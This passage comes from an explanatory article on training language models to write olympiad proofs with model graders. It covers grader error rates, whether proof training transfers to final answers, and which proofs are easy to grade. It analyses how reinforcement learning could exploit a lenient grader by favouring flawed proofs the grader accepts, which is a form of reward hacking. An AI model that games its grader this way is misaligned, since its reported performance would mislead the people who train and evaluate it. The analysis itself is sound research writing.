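A third test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With the stronger GPT-5.5, a single run of the method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct reading, a difference of about three errors. With either approach, about three-quarters of the objections were right. Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, so results could be worse on less clear-cut proofs.

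Proofs written in Lean wouldn't need a model grader, but the best model proved only 17% of the research statements in MathArena's Lean benchmark.

### How training exploits a lenient grader

Wen and colleagues' argument about final answers also applies to graded proofs. Let α now be the chance that the grader accepts a valid proof, and β the chance that it accepts a flawed one. Suppose a tenth of a model's proofs are valid, and the grader accepts 95% of those and 40% of the flawed ones. Then 79% of the accepted proofs are flawed. Valid proofs still have a higher average advantage (+0.99, against −0.11 for flawed ones), so training initially favours them.

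But β is an average over many kinds of flaw. The grader might catch most omitted cases but overlook most slips in long calculations. Flawed proofs built on long calculations would then earn rewards almost as often as valid ones, and training would make them more common, raising β even though the grader hadn't changed. If the model found a kind of flawed proof that the grader accepted more often than valid ones, training would favour it over valid proofs.

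QED-Nano tends strongly to use heavy computation on geometry problems, which could lead in this direction because such proofs are hard to check. When a team member checked a sample of its proofs against Gemini 3 Pro's marks, the only large disagreement was over a computation-heavy geometry proof for a 2025 IMO problem. The reviewer found an algebraic error and too many gaps.

Qu and colleagues found no clear evidence of reward hacking and noted that other models often tried similar approaches to this problem. GPT-OSS-20B supplied the training rewards, while Gemini graded the benchmarks. Higher marks from Gemini suggest that the model learned more than how to score well with GPT-OSS-20B, but the two graders may miss some of the same errors.

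Requiring several favourable verdicts makes a grader stricter. If three independent checks each accept 40% of flawed proofs and 95% of valid ones, requiring all three to accept a proof reduces those rates to 6.4% and 86%. Real checks aren't independent, because a well-hidden error is hard to find every time. Barkallah and colleagues found that repeated checking raised the share of errors detected in the 16 research proofs only from 66% to 71%.

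### Do proofs improve final answers, or the reverse?

QED-Nano's score on IMO-AnswerBench rose by 10 points during reinforcement learning on proofs, although the training set had no answer-only questions. This is direct evidence that a model can get better at final answers while training on proofs.

It is weaker evidence that writing proofs was the cause. Some olympiad problems ask for a value as well as a proof, and the grader's instructions limit the marks for a wrong value, so the rewards still depended partly on final answers. Reinforcement learning also shortened the excessively long outputs that fine-tuning had produced, which may have let more attempts reach an answer. A second run on final-answer problems, with the same starting model and computing power, would help separate these effects.

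Gains on proofs do not always carry over to final-answer problems. Nomos-1, an open 30-billion-parameter model trained to write proofs, scores 40.3% on IMO-ProofBench, compared with 27.6% for the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. On final answers, however, Nomos-1 scores 49.0% and the Qwen model 67.0%. The developers of Nomos-1 published no detailed training recipe, so the cause is unclear.

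Insisting on rigour can lower final-answer scores. When Qu and colleagues ran QED-Nano with DeepSeek's procedure for checking and revising proofs, its IMO-AnswerBench score fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The procedure rejected correct answers whose working skipped details, and sometimes replaced them with wrong answers that looked more rigorous. But the same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 61.5% to 69.8%.

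The only evidence for transfer in the other direction, from final answers to proofs, is a comparison between finished models. QED-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking have almost the same final-answer score (67.5% and 67.0%), but on ProofBench QED-Nano scores 44.9% and the larger model 26.1%. A high final-answer score therefore doesn't guarantee good proofs, though final-answer training may still have improved the larger model's proofs from a lower starting point.

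The person who reviewed QED-Nano's proofs also read some by its base model and found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications in them. The reviewer attributed these flaws to too much optimisation for final answers. That is plausible, since final-answer rewards don't depend on whether the reasoning is valid, but a small model might make the same mistakes after any kind of training.

### Which proofs are easy to grade

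Training with proof graders also selects problems, but by different criteria. QED-Nano's method requires each problem to have a reference solution good enough to support a marking scheme. Contest problems usually have one, but the requirement excludes unsolved research problems. Open-ended problems also remain excluded, because nobody has decided what should earn marks.

A marking scheme can also narrow the range of proofs that earn rewards. Some of the first schemes for the 2026 USAMO rejected slight variations on valid approaches. The strict prompt that Qu and colleagues used tells the grader to credit different but valid methods, but also to penalise a proof that omits a step in the scheme. If the grader follows the second instruction too closely, the model will learn to write proofs that resemble the reference solution.

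Dataset builders who want reliable rewards also have a reason to choose short, self-contained proofs. QED-Nano's training limited each response to 50,000 tokens, which was enough for 95% of the base model's attempts at olympiad problems. Many research arguments depend on a long series of lemmas, and graders miss more errors in research papers than in contest solutions.

The solve-rate filter also remains, and its results now depend on the grader. If the grader marks an unusual but valid proof as wrong, the problem can look unsolved and drop out, as can happen when an answer checker parses an interval incorrectly.

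Coverage of subjects is also uneven. Qu and colleagues excluded problems with images, and Yang and colleagues excluded all geometry. Both teams relied mainly on competition problems, so their datasets restore olympiad proofs but contain little of the mathematics in research papers or advanced textbooks.
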